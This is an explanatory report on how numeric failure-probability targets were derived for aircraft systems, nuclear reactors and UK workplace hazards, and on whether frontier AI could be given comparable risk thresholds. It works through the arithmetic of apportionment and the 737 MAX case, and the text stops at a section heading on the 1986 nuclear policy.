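# How numeric failure-probability targets in safety-critical industries were derived, and whether AI systems could have them

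## What a numeric failure target is and what goes into one

A numeric failure target is a limit on how often a system may fail dangerously, written as a probability or a rate. Regulators, standards bodies and companies set such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railways, cars and spacecraft, and engineers then have to argue that their designs meet them. The people who set each limit derived it from accident records, death rates from other causes, or what the equipment of the time could achieve, often using simple arithmetic with a few guesses in it.

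People who work on AI governance have recently asked whether general-purpose AI systems, which are built on models that can do many kinds of task and have uses their developers cannot list in advance, could have targets of this kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies should state what likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. They also thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable, for now, to let such a limit settle a decision by itself. How far the older practice applies to AI depends on what went into the older numbers and whether anyone can supply the same inputs for AI.

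### Three targets in three units

Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation guidance from 1988, under which a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures bring about, and engineers class it by its worst effect. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the American limit on reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Space agencies express the probability per mission, for example one crew lost in 300 missions, to use an invented round figure.

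The aircraft limit is numerically a hundred thousand times stricter than the reactor limit, mostly because one is set per flight hour and the other per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a reactor that runs all year and just meets its limit has a core-damage rate of about 1.1 in 100 million per hour, roughly eleven times the aircraft figure. The remaining gap disappears when each rate is multiplied by the amount of use. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 30 million hours in total, and a failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about once in 33 years. Among four hundred reactors exactly at their limit, core damage would occur about once in 25 years. The spacecraft limit of 1 in 300 is harder to compare. It covers some 4,400 hours for a six-month stay in orbit and 240 for a ten-day trip, but much of the danger lies in launch and re-entry, so an hourly average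 describes neither trip well.

Exposure is the amount of use over which a failure can happen. Engineers count it in hours, years, demands, missions or uses, depending on the equipment. Even with the exposure fixed, the consequences differ. The aircraft failure would probably kill everyone on board. Core damage might kill nobody if the containment holds, or it might contaminate land for decades. The aircraft limit also covers only one failure condition, of which an airliner has many, while the reactor limit covers every route to core damage. Comparing how strict the two limits are therefore requires specifying both the outcome and the amount of use.

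### Risk to one person and risk to a population

Much of the vocabulary here comes from Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) defines risk as the chance of something adverse happening, together with its consequences. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a railway signal wrongly showing green. A hazard may last for hours without hurting anyone, and the risk it poses depends on how often it arises and what tends to follow.

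Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given source kills a given person. The person has to be specified because a population average can be uninformative. HSE gave the example of hang-gliding, where the national average risk of death is about one in twenty million, but hardly anyone hang-glides. For an industrial plant, analysts therefore consider a hypothetical person living at a particular distance from the fence. They estimate how often each kind of failure would release something harmful, model how wind and weather would carry it to that spot, and add up the chances of death.

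Societal risk is how often accidents that kill a given number of people are expected to happen across a whole population. If one plant is beside ten houses and an identical plant is beside a town, the nearest resident of each can have the same individual risk while the possible death tolls differ a thousandfold. HSE would have liked to calculate a total "detriment" by multiplying every cost of an accident, including loss of land and political shock, by its probability. It conceded in 1992 that there was no agreed way to value these things, which left the cruder measure of how likely an accident is to kill roughly a given number of people.

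### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures are physical breakdowns, such as a relay burning out, a valve sticking or a pipe corroding, whose rate engineers can estimate from component data. Engineers usually guard against them by adding a spare component. If a valve fails to close on 1 demand in 1,000, two such valves in series will both fail on 1 demand in a million, provided they fail independently.

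A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. An identical spare doesn't protect against it, because the spare contains the same mistake. This is one form of common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Having different teams design the spares helps, but HSE reported that in software experiments, programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. No one can test a complex program on all its possible inputs, either. HSE concluded in 1992 that the lowest failure probability anyone could justifiably claim for software in a reactor's safety systems was about 1 in 10,000 per demand. A well-derived target can therefore be stricter than any evidence about the equipment could support.

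### The general formula

Most of the derivations in these industries are versions of one piece of arithmetic. Start with a tolerable rate of harm, *H*, for the whole activity. Give some share of it, *s*, to the source under study, so that this source may cause harm at a rate of *H* × *s*. Suppose the source can fail in *N* different ways, each at a rate *f*, and that any such failure leads to the harm with probability *p*. The source then causes harm at a rate of *N* × *f* × *p*. Set the two equal and solve for *f*:

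**permitted failure rate = (tolerable harm rate × share given to this source) / (number of failure types × probability that a failure causes the harm)**

In an invented example, a city's ferry regulator tolerates one fatal accident per 500,000 operating hours. Past accidents suggest that steering and control equipment causes a quarter of them, and that crews, weather and other boats cause the rest. The equipment may therefore cause one fatal accident per two million hours. Engineers list 50 ways the equipment could fail dangerously and judge that one in ten such failures would cause deaths. Fifty times one tenth is five, so each type of failure may occur at a fifth of the equipment's fatal-accident limit, or once per ten million hours.

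Dividing up a target this way is called apportionment. It happens twice in the ferry case, first between the equipment and everything else, and then among the 50 failure types. The even split among the 50 is a convenience, and a designer could let one type occur more often and require another to occur less often, as long as the total stays the same.

The inputs differ greatly in quality. The tolerable rate is a policy choice, while the share comes from accident statistics, if there are any. The count of failure types comes from engineers' lists, or from a round number that someone found plausible, yet it affects the permitted rate as much as the policy choice does. If the engineers had listed 500 types, the permitted rate would be ten times lower. An overlooked failure type gets no allowance, so any harm it causes is in addition to the tolerated total.

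A rate per hour is awkward for a function that acts only occasionally. Suppose one of the 50 failure types is an emergency stop that does not work, and a crew needs the stop once in 100 hours. To fail no more than once in ten million hours, the stop may fail on only 1 demand in 100,000. This is its probability of failure on demand, the unit process plants use for many of their safety integrity levels. The target is ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that was the most HSE would credit to software. For reactors, the regulator's answer was to back up the computer with a simpler hardwired system. If the computer fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the backup on 1 in 100, both would fail together on 1 in a million, provided their failures are independent.

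### Where a tolerable level comes from

The formula's result depends on *H*, which a regulator can set in three ways. It can measure how often the activity has killed people and require new equipment to do at least as well, which is how the aviation figure of one in a billion began. It can compare the activity with risks that people already bear from other sources, as American nuclear regulators did when they chose 0.1 percent of everyday risk as a benchmark for reactors. Or it can set the limit at what good engineering can achieve. In practice the three methods overlap, because the accident record already reflects what engineers could do, and the risks people bear reflect both.

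In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to develop a scientific way to use past records. He thought that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and risk by trial, error and correction, and that these balances should therefore be visible in the statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars for several activities. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists his findings. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with about the third power of the benefit. The death rate from disease seemed to be a psychological yardstick for judging other risks.

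Starr's results did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen refitted his data. If they had, a regulator could have read a technology's allowed risk off its benefit. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit. The involuntary curve rested on four points, one of which, natural hazards, had no benefit figure; without it the exponent was about six. The two fitted curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. The third-power pattern in miners' wages became roughly a straight line once Otway and Cohen subtracted the pay a miner would get for the same work without the danger. Individual inputs could also vary widely. Starr had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, but another reasonable method gave no more than $100. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had hedged his results, but other people were quoting them without the hedges.

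A deeper objection would hold even if the curves had fitted perfectly. People may have accepted a risk without finding it acceptable, because they didn't know about it, had no alternative or had no say. In 1978 a group of psychologists tested this by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The respondents generally thought current risks were too high. Their ratings of existing risk showed little systematic relation to benefit, but the levels they called acceptable rose with benefit. So something like Starr's trade-off may exist in people's preferences without appearing in the accident statistics.

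The survey's seventy-six respondents all belonged to one organisation, so they don't represent the public, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that an accident rate is acceptable just because it is the current one. A target based on the accident record requires an industry to do no worse than before, which may be sensible but needs its own justification.

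### The UK scheme

British regulators dealt with the problem partly by describing risks as "tolerable" rather than "acceptable". Sir Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the first version of the nuclear document followed in 1988. In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly and will keep reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is. HSE added that the final judgement belonged to Parliament and the public.

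The scheme has three regions. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable, and the activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable, and the regulator, HSE, would not usually ask for more precautions. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this scheme from nuclear power to the whole range of workplace hazards.

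| Yearly risk of death | What it marks | Where HSE got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit; also about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | A figure from the Hinkley Point inquiry that HSE judged "broadly achievable and measurable" |
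| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, for workers and the public | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life |

This table includes all three origins of a tolerable level. The workers' limit comes from the record, the lowest figure from comparison with everyday risks, and the nuclear benchmark from what designers could achieve. The limit for the public has the weakest support. HSE wrote that it "seems clear" that the public should face at most a tenth of the risk workers face, gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and noted that the result "as it happens" matched the risk of dying on the road. The lowest figure, one in a million per year, is easier to defend. A person's risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 per year, and an additional one in a million increases that risk by a hundredth of one percent.

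HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they were based on the activities that are hardest to control and most industries were already far below them. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Risktec, a risk consultancy, likewise says that a limit modelled on mining and deep-sea fishing looks quite lenient for oil, gas and petrochemical plants. Most of the practical pressure to reduce risk therefore comes from the ALARP duty, which has no numeric limit. HSE also called its figures guidelines, to be read with common sense, but industry has widely used the 2001 document to judge its own risk estimates. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the result.

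HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure goes back to a study of the chemical and fuel installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk that remained there after the operators had made improvements to be just tolerable, and that level became the standard for other sites.

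The invented ferries show how much depends on which limit a regulator starts from. If a fatal accident kills one in ten of those on board, a commuter who spends 200 hours a year on the water has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 25,000, which is inside the tolerable region. But a fleet of twenty ferries, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have a fatal accident every five years, and with 500 people on board, each accident would kill 50. HSE wrote its societal limit for industrial sites and warned against applying it to very different risks. If the city applied it to the ferries anyway, the fleet would exceed it a thousandfold. Meeting the limit would require cutting the permitted rate for each of the 50 failure types from once in ten million hours to once in ten billion.

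## Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

Regulators certified the early airliners without using failure probabilities. *Is it Safe?* (Tye and Lloyd, 1981) describes how regulators wrote separate requirements for each class of system and made manufacturers duplicate the system or provide a standby, "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion". This worked while systems were simple. Later designers added more functions whose loss could destroy the aircraft, and regulators needed a way to judge how much duplication was enough. The number that the rest of the world later adopted came from British work that began with Concorde in the 1960s.

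### The British calculation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts the calculation in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aircraft, numbered AC 25.1309-1B. By its account, the British regulator started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10 percent of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. A new aircraft's systems combined should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The regulator then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion.

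This is the general formula from the previous section with four round numbers in it:

**(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / (100 × 1) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour**

The calculation includes the 1 because engineers call a failure condition catastrophic only if they expect it to kill several people, so every occurrence counts as an accident.

Only the first of these inputs was measured, and even that was known only to an order of magnitude. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing Boeing's data, puts the fatal accident rate for commercial jets at more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and less than five in 1969. If a flight lasted two hours on average, five per million departures is 2.5 per million hours. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an account in the helicopter trade publication Vertical, puts the rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours. By that account, systems caused four accidents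 per ten million hours, and a target of one was a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's account, the target holds new aircraft to roughly the existing rate. The two accounts can justify the same 10⁻⁷ differently because a target rounded to a power of ten can stay the same even when its inputs change by a factor of four.

The 10 percent was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. European regulators wrote in their older guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, that they had chosen the hundred "arbitrarily". Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met a total of 10⁻⁷ until engineers had analysed all its systems together, which the FAA reports the British found onerous and somewhat impractical during Concorde's certification. A fixed allowance for each failure condition lets the engineers working on the brakes finish their analysis without waiting for those working on the flight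 controls.

### From Concorde to the 2024 circular

The Concorde standard capped the total probability of catastrophic failure conditions at 10⁻⁷. It set no number for an individual condition, relying instead on the rule that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. The 10⁻⁹ figure came with the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, which extended the Concorde approach to other aircraft.

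The FAA adopted the British approach in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982, but sorted aircraft functions into three categories (non-essential, essential and critical), where the British had four classes of hazard. In 1988 it revised the circular to align with European guidance. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, a technical note on applying the rule, describes the quantitative guidance in both versions as two ambiguous sentences with no supporting rationale, which companies and regulators interpreted in different ways.

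A committee of regulators and manufacturers wrote a fuller version in 2002, known as the "Arsenal" draft. European regulators adopted its recommendations in 2003. American manufacturers worked to it for two decades before the FAA updated its own rules in August 2024. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA's new rule, kept 10⁻⁹ as the "average risk" requirement and added new limits alongside it.

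### A second route, through the life of a fleet

Two British authors, E. Lloyd and W. Tye, reached the same figure another way in their book *Systematic Safety* (1982). Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers. Lloyd and Tye wanted catastrophic system failures to happen "virtually never" in the whole life of a fleet. They assumed a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours in total. If a hundred failure conditions each occur at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one or another of them will occur about once in 33 years, roughly the working life of the fleet.

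This route assumes the same hundred conditions as the first, so it doesn't confirm it independently. But it gives 10⁻⁷ a meaning that doesn't depend on the accident record of the 1960s. The target is also more lenient than "virtually never" suggests. If all hundred conditions were at their limits, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Lloyd and Tye presumably expected most conditions to be well below the limit.

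### The scale from minor to catastrophic

The figure for catastrophic failures is the lowest on a scale in which the permitted probability falls as the effect gets worse. The FAA now assigns a probability to four classes of failure, but not to a fifth, "no safety effect".

| Class of failure condition | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Official term |
|---|---|---|---|
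| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 1 in 100,000 | Remote |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | Extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Extremely improbable |

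Each step down the table is a hundred times stricter. The FAA's history explains the last figure but gives no calculation for the other three. The limits are approximate because component failure data are too imprecise for exact comparisons. The FAA requires a probability "on the order of" each figure, and for the two strictest classes it may accept a result up to three times higher, so a manufacturer that calculates three in a billion for a catastrophic condition may still comply.

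### How engineers calculate the average

The unit is the average probability per flight hour, which engineers calculate in four steps. First, they define an average flight for the aircraft type, including its length and its phases from take-off to landing. Second, they calculate the probability that the failure condition arises on one such flight. Third, they average this probability over all the flights between inspections, because it can rise from flight to flight as some parts may have failed unnoticed on an earlier one. Finally, they divide by the length of the average flight in hours.

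That last division can hide a risk. MathPages gives an example with two systems. One can fail catastrophically at any moment, at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other is dangerous only in the first half hour of each flight, when its rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so its probability of failing catastrophically is 10⁻⁸ per flight. On ten-hour flights, both systems average 10⁻⁹ per hour and just pass. On two-hour flights, the first still averages 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the second averages 5 × 10⁻⁹. The second system is equally reliable on each flight, but an aircraft making two-hour flights takes off five times as often for the same number of flight hours.

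In the 2024 circular, the FAA rules out this kind of averaging. If a failure condition matters only in one phase of flight, engineers must divide its probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The second system then has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour on both aircraft, which is ten times the limit.

### Rules that apply whatever the probability

Meeting the numeric target is not enough to get a design approved. The oldest additional requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Engineers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives. In 1988 the FAA said in general terms that it would not accept a single failure as extremely improbable, and in 2024 it wrote the ban explicitly into the regulation. One reason for such a rule is that a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for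 a single part would be nearly impossible to check, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Two parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours are far easier to test, and engineers can then combine their failure rates in the calculation.

Because that calculation depends on independence, the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of one another. If one burst pipe could soak three computers, for example, losing all three counts as a single failure. The agency exempts failures that any experienced engineer would agree will not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

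The probability calculations leave out some causes of accidents. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. If the crew can recognise a failure and respond without being overloaded, engineers may assume the response succeeds, which in effect gives success a probability of 1. Engineers also don't assign probabilities to mistakes in software and design. Manufacturers guard against these with a development process that is more rigorous the worse the consequences could be.

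The FAA sets two further limits for hidden failures. If a backup valve jams and nothing in the cockpit shows it, every flight until the next inspection is one failure away from disaster, even if the average risk over all flights is very low. The limits apply to catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, at least one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of the remaining failure must be on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. A design exactly at both limits would have a combined probability of 1 in 100 million per flight hour, ten times the one-in-a-billion target, so it must do better on at least one of them.

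### A worked case

The FAA gives an example in Appendix D of the circular, using components identified only by code and an average flight of 2.5 hours. Seven combinations of failures could each produce the same catastrophic condition. In the first, component A001 fails in flight at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its chance of failing on one flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Component L001 fails unnoticed at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has failed by the time of the check is 4 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 10⁻⁹ for the flight. The FAA calculates the probabilities of the other six combinations the same way.

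| Failures that must coincide | Chance per 2.5-hour flight (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Result under the hidden-failure limits |
|---|---|---|
| A001, with L001 hidden | 10 | Fails: L001 is too likely to be present |
| A002, with L003 hidden | 5 | Fails: A002 is too frequent |
| A004, with L003 hidden | 2.5 | Fails: A002 and A004 together are too frequent |
| A004, with L005 hidden | 2.5 | Passes |
| A002 and A005 | 1.25 | Exempt: neither failure is hidden |
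| A003, with L004 hidden | 0.016 | Passes |
| A002, with L001 and L002 hidden | 1 | Exempt: it takes three failures |

The seven add up to 22.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, or about 2.2 in a billion. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.89 in a billion per flight hour, so the design meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement. The true average is lower still, because the FAA uses the chance that a hidden failure is present at the end of the inspection interval, when that chance is highest.

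In the FAA's table, two of the hidden failure rates are missing a minus sign in the exponent, so they read as a million failures per hour instead of the one per million hours that the results require. The table also adds the probabilities of A002 and A004 on one flight and mislabels the sum, 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, as a rate per flight hour. The correct hourly figure is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Both figures exceed the limit of 10⁻⁵, so the combination fails.

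So a design can meet the average limit and still break the hidden-failure limits in three of its seven combinations. On a flight where L003 has already failed, the chance of catastrophe is 3 in 100,000 per hour, which is 30,000 times the average limit. The remedies are fairly ordinary maintenance checks. If mechanics checked L001 every 250 hours, the chance of it being present would fall to exactly 1 in 1,000. If they checked L003 before every flight, the rule would no longer apply to it, because it could not stay hidden from one flight to the next.

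### The number against today's flying

Commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which excludes smaller jets and those built in Russia and China. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, system failures would cause about eight severe accidents a year. If all of those jets shared a single failure condition with a probability at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would occur about once in 13 years.

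The actual record is much better. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in the ten years to 2025 and attributes three to the failure of a system other than the engines and two to engine failure. Three out of 31 is also about 10 percent, so the British estimate that looked roughest still fits, although the count is small and Boeing assigns each accident only one principal cause.

The starting figure of one accident per million hours is out of date. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. Boeing's totals imply an average flight of about 2.4 hours, so the rate is about one per 13 million hours from all causes. The British allowed systems alone to cause accidents more often than this. If a regulator repeated the calculation today, with the same 10 percent share for systems and the same hundred failure conditions, each condition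 would be allowed a probability of about one in 13 billion per flight hour.

Fleet sizes have changed as much as the accident rate since Lloyd and Tye wrote. Ladkin notes that 1,115 Boeing 787s were in service when he wrote, and that the 737 and the Airbus A320 are each far more numerous. If each 787 flies 3,000 hours a year and each of its hundred catastrophic failure conditions occurs at the maximum permitted rate, the fleet would have one such failure every three years. Lloyd and Tye had wanted one every 33 years. In the same discussion, Koopman (2024), who works mainly on car safety, calls 10⁻⁹ a legacy number. He thinks it might easily be 10 to 100 times too permissive if the aim is that no aircraft of a type should ever suffer such a failure.

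The assumption of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions matters just as much. If an aircraft had a thousand, each at 10⁻⁹, the total would be 10⁻⁶, which is the accident rate the British started from, and that rate included accidents caused by pilots, weather and maintenance. Modern aircraft have more critical functions than Concorde did, and those functions share computers and power supplies. The limit on each condition stays the same however many conditions engineers find, so the limit alone does not keep the total at 10⁻⁷.

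The FAA answers all these objections by saying that it has left the values unchanged since Concorde because service has shown that the safety actually achieved "continues to be acceptable". It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that a manufacturer who meets 10⁻⁹ has still not complied if experience indicates that the failure can happen. On this view, the outdated inputs matter little because the number is one of several tools.

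The accident record partly supports that answer. The method nominally permits eight system-related accidents a year and fewer than one has been recorded, so as a whole it has clearly not been too lax. But we cannot tell from the record how much of this is due to the number and how much to the rules around it. Airliners might have been just as safe with 10⁻⁸ and the ban on single failures. Koopman gives a better reason for leaving the figure alone, which is that unanticipated failures become the main danger once the permitted probability is low enough. A stricter limit on anticipated failures would then change very little.

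### The 737 MAX

The scale protects an aircraft only if engineers put each failure condition in the right class. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a function called MCAS read one sensor at a time and automatically pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. Faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

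Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would notice the movement and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the assessment in 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings at once.

Because Boeing classed the condition as major, it was allowed to occur once in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times as often as a catastrophic one. In a fleet of 350 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, that is about ten times a year, whereas a catastrophic condition would be allowed about once in a thousand years. More importantly, the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rules would not have allowed one sensor to trigger it, however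 reliable the sensor was.

Boeing now records 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures for the 737 MAX, against 0.08 for the previous generation of 737. Accident records can easily understate system failures. Boeing's tables list no fatal accidents under system failures in the Asia-Pacific region for the past decade, so the Lion Air crash must be under another heading, presumably loss of control.

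Strictly speaking, the MCAS accidents do not contradict the FAA's appeal to service experience, because Boeing never held MCAS to the 10⁻⁹ limit. They do count against the assumption about pilots, and the guidance on that assumption has changed. In 2020 Congress instructed the FAA to stress clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. Under the 2024 circular, manufacturers must verify that crews will recognise a warning and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all, but the FAA still does not ask for the probability that crews will recognise the warning and respond in time.

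### Electric air taxis

European regulators have applied the airliner figure to small electric aircraft that take off vertically. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2019 special condition and its accompanying guidance allow a catastrophic failure condition no more than once in a billion flight hours if the aircraft carries paying passengers or flies over cities, even if it has only a few seats. Koopman describes the targets for autonomous air taxis with one or two seats as controversial and says some proposals are closer to what is usual for cars than for large jets.

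The case for a looser limit is that each accident would kill fewer people. That reduces the societal risk but not the risk to each passenger. Large fleets would also have more accidents, which would quickly offset the lower death toll of each one. If 5,000 air taxis each flew 2,000 hours a year, and each had a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, there would be about one accident a year. At 10⁻⁷ per condition, there would be about a hundred.

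These aircraft have no accident record from which to derive a target, and nobody knows whether a hundred is a reasonable count of catastrophic failure conditions for a machine with many rotors, large batteries and computerised controls. The flight hour is also an awkward unit. An air taxi on 15-minute trips takes off and lands four times an hour, so failures that are dangerous only near the ground have many more chances to occur per flight hour than they do on an airliner.

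## Nuclear power: a fraction of everyday risk

The British aviation regulator could start with the rate of severe accidents because airliners crashed often enough for it to be measured. American nuclear regulators could not do this, because by the end of the 1970s no accident at a commercial power reactor in the United States had killed a member of the public. They started instead with death rates from other causes, and decided that a reactor could raise those rates by no more than a thousandth.

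Until the 1970s, US nuclear regulators hardly asked how likely an accident was. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), assumed that certain serious accidents would happen and required each plant to have enough containment, and enough distance from towns, to cope with them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history, says that nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of a water-cooled reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Analysts using that method, probabilistic risk assessment, list the events that could start an accident, trace how the safety systems might then work or fail, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

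### One in a million, for two different accidents

In 1967, before the method existed, the engineer F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a numeric criterion for judging possible reactor accidents by their frequency and by how much iodine-131 they would release, measured in curies. Such a criterion is a line on a graph of frequency against release, and the larger the release, the lower the acceptable frequency. Suppose, using invented figures, that the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 10,000 years. If frequency multiplied by release is constant along the line, it allows 10,000 curies once in 100,000 years. A steeper line would allow the larger release less often.

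Like the aviation limit on each failure condition, a line of this kind applies to each accident separately, so it does not cap the total risk.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They were studying ordinary disturbances during which a reactor's emergency shutdown fails. Serious meant causing doses above those in the siting rules, which were 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 25 rem is roughly eighty times what an American receives from natural sources in a year. A dose that size would not normally make anyone ill straight away.

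The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, gave Congress the same figure in 1976, but it defined a serious accident as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. That is far worse than a dose of 25 rem at the fence, so its proposal was much more lenient than the first. The NRC's history gives no calculation for either proposal.

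### The proposals of 1980 and 1981

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Two official inquiries then told the NRC to state more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The ACRS drafted trial limits in October 1980, and three proposals from industry circulated at about the same time.

| Proposal | Main figures | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS | Large-scale fuel melt less than once in 10,000 reactor-years; fewer than 2 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours, with 10 as the upper limit | Pollution from coal, which kills an estimated 10 to 200 people for the same electricity |
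| Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body | Yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed person; fewer than 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts; serious core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | A small addition to existing death rates; an accident like Three Mile Island no more than once in several decades |
| Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute | Yearly risk of death no higher than 1 in 10,000, with a design target of 1 in 100 million | Everyday risks that people accept; a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards |
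| General Atomic, a reactor company | No identifiable injury to the public from accidents more frequent than once in 10,000 reactor-years | The expected life of the whole American nuclear programme |

The ACRS set one limit on the chance of fuel melting and another on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. It doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that melting would happen far less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. The second limit would require a good containment as well.

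The committee also wanted an accident that kills many people to count for more than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents, so it gave early deaths a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is an exponent, as it would have to be to give large accidents extra weight, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 deaths.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had a stricter limit on total deaths than the ACRS, the regulator's own advisers. A 1,000-megawatt plant running all year produces 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the ACRS goal works out at about 1.75 cancer deaths a year, compared with 0.1 for the Forum's. Starr thought industry might accept strict limits because a company that melts a core loses its reactor even if nobody outside is hurt, so protecting the investment may take more safety than protecting the public. He still wanted the NRC to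 require measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote sites.

General Atomic based its reasoning on the total operating time of all reactors, much as Lloyd and Tye did for a fleet of aircraft. It took an accident frequency of once in 10,000 reactor-years to mean a 50 percent chance of one accident over the whole American programme. That implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years, or 175 reactors for 40 years each. An accident ten times rarer would then have about a 93 percent chance of never happening, and one a hundred times rarer a 99 percent chance. The company would have left accidents in the rarest group out of the design requirements.

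None of the four proposals became policy, but three of them used the same dividing line, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, for reasons unrelated to background death rates.

### The policy of 1986

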